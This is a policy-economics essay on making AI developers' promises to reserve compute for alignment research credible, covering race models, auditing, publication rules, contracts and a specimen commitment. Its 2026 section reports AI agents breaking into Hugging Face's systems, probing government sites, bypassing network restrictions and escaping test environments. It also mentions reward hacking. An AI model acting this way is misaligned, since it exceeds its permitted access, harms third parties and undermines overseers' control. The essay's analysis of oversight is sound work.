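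The middle range may start at a very high level of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with the same pattern. Two developers that always play safe earn 59 each, while one that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if cutting corners carries at least a 51.5 percent risk of disaster. Mutual corner-cutting remains stable until the risk reaches about 92 percent. These thresholds depend on the game's payoffs, but they show that a shared fear of disaster may not be enough to keep both developers playing safe when cutting corners can earn about twice as much.

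A compute reservation could make pacing easier by speeding up safety research. In the Fudenberg and Koh example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the limits to 0.4 and 0.8, so firms facing a hazard of 0.9 could no longer sustain a race. But in their model, safety advances without firms giving up any resources. A developer that used its own compute to advance safety would bear the whole burden itself. If it published the results, its rival would get the same protection without reserving any compute, so each developer would prefer that the other do the research.

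Pacing also fails if a firm can build up a lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. In the middle range of hazard, the firms can no longer sustain pacing if this delay exceeds a certain maximum. Developers do have such hidden models, including the unreleased ones METR measured at Anthropic.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent when every team knows all of them. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how close their rivals are but cannot punish one that cuts corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can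 respond by racing. It is therefore more useful for a developer to show rivals that it is still keeping its compute promise than to show them how capable its latest model is.

Even a developer with good information about its rivals may not be willing to move first. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, each wants to stop only after confirming that the other has. If they also have too little trust in each other's rationality, neither stops in any equilibrium and disaster is certain. Developers can restart a training run, so their position is less extreme, but they face the same temptation to wait for someone else.

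### Keeping the promise and racing anyway

A developer could also keep its promise fully and still lose part of the benefit. Gan's model fixes each developer's safety share, so it can't show whether a developer would use its reserved compute for other work. It does show how fast competing developers go with the rest of their compute.

Gan measures this by how much hazard an extra month of delay must remove before a developer accepts it. If one rule sets the pace for everyone, the month only has to remove 0.25 percent, enough to make up for waiting longer for the rewards. For a competing developer, the figure is

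N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 percent.

Here N is the number of developers (three), r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ is how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is three times r because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second is larger because a developer that slows down alone loses some of its chance of winning. The total falls to 5 percent with two developers and rises to 10.6 percent with four, so one more close rival makes restraint considerably harder.

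If only one developer cuts capability research almost to zero, as Gan's common rule would require, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three follow the rule. A developer's leaders could use this to justify breaking a promise, arguing that being the only one to keep it would hurt the company badly and make the world only somewhat safer.

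Gan also tests what happens if all three developers have to give safety research 25 percent of their compute. They respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because safety research makes speed less dangerous. Risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent. A rough interpolation between Gan's other results suggests that risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept capability research at 50 percent. The developers could therefore all keep a promise of 25 percent and still undo about a quarter of its benefit.

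A response this large is hard to believe, because it leaves no compute for customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs, so they lose nothing by cutting customers off. Gan also chose κ so that the three developers would put exactly half their compute into capability research. Strong competition is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75, a competing developer accepts a month's delay if it removes 1.7 percent of hazard, which is still about seven times the figure under a common rule.

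### Why a developer might keep its word

There is good reason to think that two of the example's numbers make a breach look too attractive: the value of 1 for lost safety research and the 10 points gained by diverting the compute.

A developer may need alignment research to make models that people can use. If it would lose 8 instead of 1 by giving up the research, a penalty of 2 would be enough to make it keep the promise in the crunch. If it would lose more than 10, it would keep the promise without any penalty. Jensen and colleagues allow for this case with a low or even negative θ. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

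OpenAI's history supports this. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist writes that concrete progress on alignment has been closely tied to general AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, was key to making the first AI assistants. A developer that stopped such work would soon have a worse product.

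But this incentive doesn't cover all alignment research equally. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether a model tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, whether it holds to good principles in unfamiliar situations. Customers quickly notice an agent that ignores instructions, but they may never see how a model would behave if it believed nobody was supervising it, which is one of Pachocki's main concerns. The developer would probably do work with a clear commercial benefit even without a promise. A reservation is most useful for the rest, where the developer's own valuation may well be close to 1.

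The other reason is that extra compute may speed up capability research only a little. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute. A developer that moved a 5 percent reserve to capability research, raising that research's share of compute from 50 to 55 percent, would finish the 18-month period about 16 days early. In the baseline contest, this would improve its chance of winning by 0.9 points, which is worth slightly less than the safety research it gave up. A developer might therefore keep a small reservation even without a penalty for breaking it, but would be much more tempted to break a reservation of 25 percent.

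This argument looks weaker once AI systems do the research, because a sudden delivery of chips then adds researchers as well as experiments. Pachocki also seems to think compute is still valuable. He writes that significant improvements in algorithms tend to go with access to compute, and that OpenAI focuses on AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks a great acceleration would be the right collective choice. A company can believe everyone should slow down and still use its own chips to speed up.

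Pachocki also says the best argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others. Under pressure from rivals, a developer's leaders might sincerely believe for this reason that diverting the reserved compute was the safer choice. But their company would stand to gain from that decision, which could bias their judgment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

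In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's revision is close to what the race models predict. The original pledge applied however close rivals were, whereas the new policy makes a pause depend on a lead, much as safety does in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. Anthropic revised the policy openly, so it didn't secretly break its word, and the pledge was about pausing rather than compute. There is also a reasonable case for the change, since one developer's pause does little if its rivals continue. But a developer that can rewrite a promise doesn't need to break it. In the worked example,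 rewriting the promise would have to leave the developer as badly off as breaking it, or the developer would rewrite it.

OpenAI's actions in August, however, suggest that a developer might keep the promise. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Mowshowitz counts three pauses in response. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its frontier models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks. It also stopped many uses of Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August.

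Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to both alignment research and new monitoring systems. He gave no figure for alignment research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. The 2023 pledge was also for 20 percent, but of a quite different base. If the monitored inference used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring it would take only another 5 percent of the total. Most of this monitoring also checks models that OpenAI is training, testing or using, so it is closer to a routine part of capability research than to a reserve for alignment.

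In September OpenAI paused again. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links the pause to incidents over the summer, while the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links it to an agent that got around network restrictions on 20 September. In both accounts, the company acted after something had gone wrong.

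The pauses are good evidence for the first of the two opposing arguments. According to Heath, Altman said OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called OpenAI a rational company pursuing its self-interest, since nobody wants to train models that hack their way out of their test environments and create legal liability. Mowshowitz mostly agrees about the motive, but he thinks the industry has invested so little in alignment that the shortage now hurts its profits. On that view, self-interest leads developers to spend on alignment only after they have neglected it for so long that they can't safely continue.

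The same events are weak evidence about whether capability research can use extra compute well. When OpenAI held the largest run for several weeks, it may have had few better uses for those chips, or it may have made a large sacrifice. Mowshowitz notes that outsiders can't tell how painful the pauses were. Altman said that the pauses would affect later releases and that the company still expected to ship new models soon.

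Acting after an incident is also weaker evidence of reliability than keeping an earlier promise, because a developer that cares only about its own interests would often do the same. Suppose we think a developer is equally likely to be reliable, meaning that it usually keeps promises even when breaking them would benefit it, or unreliable. After a serious incident, a reliable developer might pause 90 percent of the time and an unreliable one 80 percent, because continuing has become risky for the company too. Seeing a pause then raises the probability that the developer is reliable only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose the developer has promised compute and a crunch has come in which breaking the promise would benefit it. If a reliable developer keeps the promise 90 percent of the time and an unreliable one 20 percent, seeing it kept raises the probability to 82 percent. The percentages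 are invented, but the second result is higher because the two kinds of developer differ more in how often they keep a promise against their interests than in how often they pause after an incident.

A developer responding to an incident also sets its own terms. OpenAI decided after the fact which work to stop, how much compute to move and when it had done enough, so nobody could compare its actions with an amount fixed beforehand. It described its new approach as going beyond its existing Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This is to its credit, but it also means that the August measures did more than fulfil an earlier commitment.

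The September pause is a slightly better test. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and within three weeks the company paused again. This is some evidence that OpenAI would keep a promise, but "as needed" left the decision entirely to OpenAI, so it could have continued training without clearly breaking its word. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer handed over a promised amount of compute on the promised date when a rival had just released a better model and none of the developer's own models had misbehaved.

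## What could make the promise binding and checkable?

Under OpenAI's pledge, outsiders could neither measure how much of the promised compute the company delivered nor demand the rest. Measurement has to come first, because a penalty is useless if nobody can show that the developer fell short.

### What an auditor can see

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). In passages that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Even its estimate of the share of research compute that went to safety relied on best-effort labels. Gan concludes that developers do not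 yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

A developer's total compute is easier to check than the share that goes to alignment research. The developer pays for its chips and electricity and has to account for the money in its financial statements. Gan also cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, that compliance with rules on large training runs can be verified by monitoring chips, and that cloud providers can tell training from inference. An auditor could therefore establish roughly how many chips a developer has and how many of them are training models.

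None of this shows what the training is for. Suppose an agent trains a coding model to stop exploiting flaws in the programs that score its work. Safety researchers might want this run to study reward hacking, and a product team might want it to sell a better coding model, but the chips do the same arithmetic either way. Inference is no easier to classify, because the chips behave the same whether an agent is writing notes on deception or on faster training. The auditor has to read the code, the instructions and the results, and may still be unsure because one run can serve both purposes.

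Nobody could read every job, but an auditor could check a random sample, drawn so that bigger jobs are more likely to come up. If a fraction f of the reserved chip-hours went to capability research, and the auditor recognises such a job with probability d, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − f × d)^n.

If a tenth of the chip-hours are misused and an auditor samples 50 jobs, an auditor who always recognises capability research has a 99.5 percent chance of catching the developer. An auditor who recognises it half the time still has a 92 percent chance. But if the developer disguises the work so well that the auditor recognises only one in ten of the disguised jobs, the chance falls to 39 percent, and the auditor would have to sample about 300 jobs to raise it to 95 percent. Access to the records is therefore not enough if the auditor lacks the skill to interpret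 them.

### Publishing the work

The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could distinguish safety research from capability research, because companies know much more about their own research and most of it probably mixes the two. Its publication rule is meant to make the distinction matter less. By default, a developer would have to publish the code and results of everything it ran on the reserved compute. If it used the chips for capability research, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

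Gan's model of competing developers suggests that having to publish would weaken the temptation by removing most of the private gain from a discovery. Suppose one of three equal developers discovers something that would put it two months ahead. If it keeps the discovery secret, its chance of winning rises from 33 to about 37 percent. If it has to publish, and rivals copy the discovery quickly enough to cut its lead to half a month, its chance rises to only about 34 percent. This works only if the developer has to publish quickly, because with a six-month delay it could use a discovery for a third of an 18-month crunch period before anyone else saw it.

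The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions. With prior approval, developers could withhold some kinds of code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture (its internal design). Safety researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would have full access to the original records and would be instructed to make sure that any progress in capability was published.

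Without these exceptions, a strict publication rule would push researchers towards older or openly available models, because a company won't want to use its production code and newest algorithms in experiments that it has to publish. Chen and colleagues could still have run their main experiments, which used small open-weight models. Their test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 would have been harder to publish in full, and it was closer to the problem that reserved compute is supposed to solve. Wen and colleagues found no clear benefit when they tried one of their agents' methods on a production model, which suggests that research confined to small open models could miss a lot.

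Publication has two other drawbacks. It gives capability findings to foreign developers as well as domestic ones, which is one reason the AI Futures Project limits the rule to safety research when only the US is pacing. Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise them.

The group considers another scheme about as promising. Developers would keep their research secret, and outside auditors would check that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much each developer would gain by using any capability findings in its frontier models, and regulators would adjust the safety minimum accordingly. Researchers could then work freely on secret models, and regulators would learn how much safety work advances capability, which was the most useful information for them in Gan's tests.

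But this scheme requires the kind of judgement the publication rule was designed to avoid. Auditors would have to predict the commercial value of a research finding while the company that stood to gain argued that the value was small. The AI Futures Project argues that a bribe to ignore misused compute is easier to expose than a biased risk assessment, because how compute was used is closer to a matter of fact. This protection weakens as an audit depends more on opinion. It therefore seems best to require publication by default and let auditors judge a limited amount of secret work.

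Neither scheme guarantees useful research, so someone who wants the research to succeed has to choose the projects. A developer could comply fully with the publication rule by running the same experiment with ten thousand random seeds and publishing all the results.

### Who could undo the promise?

Good records would show that a developer had broken its promise, but they wouldn't prevent the developer from breaking it. The previous section's example suggests judging a commitment device by how hard it would be for the developer to undo under pressure.

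| Device | Who can undo it | How fast | Cost of undoing it | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The developer's leaders | At once | Lost trust, resignations | OpenAI's 20 percent |
| Board rule | Directors, or the shareholders who control them | Days or weeks | A recorded vote, perhaps resignations | Board committees on AI safety |
| Contract with a penalty | Either side under the exit terms, or both by agreement | 90 days to many years | Whatever the contract specifies | Contracts for cloud computing |
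| Compute or money held by an independent body | The body's trustees | Slowly, if the developer cannot replace them | A legal fight over property | Companies that own chips and lease them out |
| Agreement among developers | Any member | At once | Rivals stop complying too | Joint work on safety standards |
| Law | Legislators, or a regulator with discretion | Days to years | Political opposition | Minimum-spending rules for health insurers |

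The most prominent recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, a team to test them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord reserves no compute for safety research, as Gan points out, and does not specify whether any should be taken from customers or capability research. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

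The accord could still help with checking, because an auditor already inside a company to test its controls could also sample its safety jobs and send the results to the board committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. If each company chose its own, their compute figures would be as hard to compare as Anthropic's 6 percent and Dean and Larsen's 4 percent. The accord also says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

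Board rules are a little stronger than pledges, because changing them requires a proposal and a vote. How much stronger depends on who controls the board. At Anthropic, the seven founders together hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who will make up most of the board. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

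With this structure, the founders could protect a compute reserve from investors who wanted the chips for something else, but they could also abolish it themselves. At a critical moment, they would be under pressure from rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to those rivals unless it succeeds at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A board rule would be most likely to hold if the founders disagreed with one another.

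### Contracts that bind, and contracts that don't

Developers already bind themselves for years when they buy compute. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to a Reuters report cited by IBTimes UK and based on an earlier draft of the company's filing. About 80 percent of this either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. A developer that can accept such terms from a cloud provider could in principle accept them from an alignment organisation.

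A contract's exit terms determine how firmly it binds the parties. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing about a deal under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. The total is nearly $45 billion over three years, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is only about $3.75 billion. A safety contract with the same clause would let a developer give notice at the start of an 18-month crunch period and take back its chips for the last 15 months.

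Contracts with cloud providers also have a party that will sue if it isn't paid. A compute promise needs a party willing to enforce it too, such as a nonprofit with a right to the chips. Without that right, the developer and its cloud provider could agree to change the terms, and nobody else could object.

The penalty would have to be very large. In the earlier example, the penalty for a breach in a crunch had to be at least 9 percent of the value of winning, or $90 billion if winning were worth $1 trillion. Under Gan's milder assumptions about competition, moving a reserve of a quarter of all compute to capability research raises the chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. If the lost safety research is again worth 1 point to the developer, a penalty of about $30 billion would be enough. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026,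 so it could pay either amount, but few companies would agree in advance to risk so much.

Even if a developer agreed to a large penalty, US courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the harm it is meant to compensate. A safer measure of harm would be the price of buying the missing compute elsewhere, which rises in a shortage but would probably still be well below the value of winning. A lawsuit could also outlast the crunch, and compensation paid three years later would not help align a model the developer has already built.

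### Putting the chips in other hands

A commitment would be more reliable if the developer had to take something back to break it. Companies already lease chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes AI XPV Platform, which borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The racks serve as collateral for the debt if Anthropic stops paying. This arrangement is meant to protect lenders, but an alignment trust could use a similar one. The trust would own the chips, lease them to the developer for ordinary work and recall them when the trigger condition was met.

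Owning the chips matters less if they sit in the developer's own buildings, where its staff control them. If a cloud provider hosted the chips and gave the trust its own account, the developer's leaders couldn't reassign them without persuading or suing both the trust and the provider. The provider would need to be reliable too, and some providers compete with the developers they serve.

A developer can hand over money more easily than chips. Anthropic's filing lists a public benefit subsidiary that holds about 847 million shares, just under 5 percent of the company. At the $74 share price that Mint assumes, these would be worth about $63 billion, or three and a half years of Anthropic's total compute spending at the rate of early 2026. But Anthropic wholly owns the subsidiary, so it is not independent. If a similar fund were independent and had a duty to buy alignment compute, its wealth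 would rise and fall with the developer's share price. It would be richest when the developer was ahead, which is useful if the leading developer's models most need alignment. However, its trustees would lose the fund money by criticising the company.

An outside body would still depend on the developer for the best models. The developer could delay or restrict access to them while obeying every contract clause about chips, so the contract would also have to guarantee access to the models.

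### Binding the rivals as well

Every arrangement so far binds only one developer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, though the company will accept evaluators who work inside it. Anthropic's leaders might be more willing to promise compute if competitors made the same promise.

This kind of conditional promise keeps rivals from gaining when one developer holds back, but a single breach can end the arrangement because the other developers are then free to stop complying too. A breach is most likely in a crunch. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that members would need to detect a breach quickly, so monthly or weekly figures would be much more useful than annual ones. The AI Futures Project thinks developers that all trusted the same outside assessments could reduce risk step by step, each responding to the others, but it calls this very fragile. Competitors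 that agree on how to use their capacity might also face antitrust claims unless the government approves the arrangement.

The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly about standards and best practices, and they could discuss compute at those meetings. But Microsoft and Amazon, which sell Anthropic much of its compute, would be missing. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

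A law could bind every developer in the country, and no company could opt out by changing its policy. Governments already enforce minimum spending shares in other industries. The US Affordable Care Act requires health insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums, depending on the market, on medical care and improving its quality. Insurers that spend less must refund the difference to customers. A formula determines the refund, so regulators do not have to prove bad intent. Medical care is probably easier to recognise than safety research, but a compute law could use the same automatic remedy.

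Laws also change, and regulators can grant exemptions. The AI Futures Project expects that the US would speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent, and developers would argue that it was. A legal minimum therefore addresses domestic competition better than foreign competition. It also has to be in place before the crunch, and the group thinks that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may require an act of Congress.

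### When researchers cannot use the chips

If nobody can undo a commitment, the developer must also keep it when it turns out to be a mistake. Agents may run out of promising experiments, as they did halfway through Chen and colleagues' larger run, or produce results faster than people can check them. At Anthropic's early 2026 rate of spending, a quarter of its compute would cost about $4.5 billion a year. If researchers could use only half of that compute, Anthropic would waste more than $2 billion a year.

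The lost revenue could be much larger. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion on the compute that served them, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of compute. At the same rate, selling $2 billion of idle compute would earn around $14 billion. Additional customers would probably pay less than the average one, but Anthropic would still face strong pressure to sell the idle compute.

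This pressure is a reason to decide in advance where unused chips go. If they return to the general pool, the developer gains whenever alignment research uses fewer chips, so its leaders have a motive to slow that research by refusing projects or delaying access to models. If the chips can go only to outside customers, the developer earns revenue without directly speeding up its capability research. Some of that revenue will eventually buy chips for capability research, but obtaining new capacity takes 12 to 18 months, which limits the effect during a crunch.

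Serving customers also creates loopholes. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer could sell compute to an outside company, which would use it to generate training data and sell that data back. The developer could also train on records of what its customers did. The group would ban both practices.

Researchers also need to be able to get the chips back. Unused chip-hours can't be stored, but the trust could record them as a debt that the developer repays later. If researchers left 10,000 chips unused for 90 days, the developer would owe 21.6 million chip-hours, which it could repay by providing 10,000 extra chips for the next 90 days. Such debts need a limit, because if several years of them fell due in a crunch, the developer would have a much stronger reason to break the promise.

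### A specimen commitment

The terms below combine these elements in a contract between a developer and an independent trust whose trustees the developer cannot dismiss. A cloud provider hosts the trust's chips in the trust's own account. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Base | All compute that the developer and its affiliates own, rent or control in each quarter, including compute for customers, counted in H100-equivalent chip-hours. |
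| Amount | 5 percent of the base from the day of signing, and 25 percent after the trigger. The reserve contains the same mix of old and new chips as capability research. |
| Trigger | An independent evaluator, with access to unreleased models, estimates that AI leads half of the developer's research or that capability is advancing at least twice as fast as before October 2025. The central estimate decides. If the developer withholds access for 30 days, the trigger fires. |
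| Recipient | Alignment research that the trust approves, inside the developer or at nonprofits, with use of the developer's most capable models. Monitoring customer traffic does not count. |
| Reporting | Public totals every month, and every week after the trigger. Auditors sample jobs. Researchers publish code and results within 60 days, but auditors may keep up to a third of the work secret. |
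| Release | Chips that researchers cannot use serve outside customers, never capability research, and return within seven days of a request. The developer repays up to one quarter's unused chip-hours. The trust may lower the share for one quarter at a time, but not because a rival is ahead. |
| Penalty | The developer owes double any shortfall in the next quarter, from chips it uses for capability research. After a second shortfall, the cloud provider moves those chips to the trust's account. |

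A developer with 1.1 million H100-equivalents would owe 55,000 of them at first, or about 119 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If it provided only 30,000 chips, it would be 54 million chip-hours short and would owe an extra 108 million the next quarter, which would raise its reserve to 105,000 chips, or 9.5 percent of its compute. The penalty is in chips because a delay in capability research matters more to a racing developer than a fine it can easily afford.

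The trigger might fire soon, since METR's central estimate for Anthropic was already just short of a doubling. Firing early would be less of a problem than with a rigid share, because most of the 275,000 chips could serve customers until the trust had enough good projects and reviewers. But capability research would lose the chips at once, so a developer would probably resist the clause. It might agree to only the standing 5 percent, where Gan's model suggests it would gain little by cheating.

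The contract has no exemption for a close race because an exemption would release the developer in exactly the conditions the reserve is meant for. But a company might refuse to sign a promise with no exemption, or sign it and later break it openly. If the company broke it, the trust would have to decide whether to take chips from the developer that cares most about safety while less careful rivals kept theirs. An agreement or law covering the other developers would make the trust less likely to face that choice.

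Access to models is the hardest term to enforce, because the cloud provider can supply chips without the developer's help but has no copy of the developer's models. The developer could deposit a copy of each new model with the provider, for the trust to use if the developer withheld access. But each copy would give thieves another target, and the AI Futures Project judges that US companies are far from secure against foreign governments. Until security improves, the trust would have to run its research through the developer's systems, where the developer could still slow it down.
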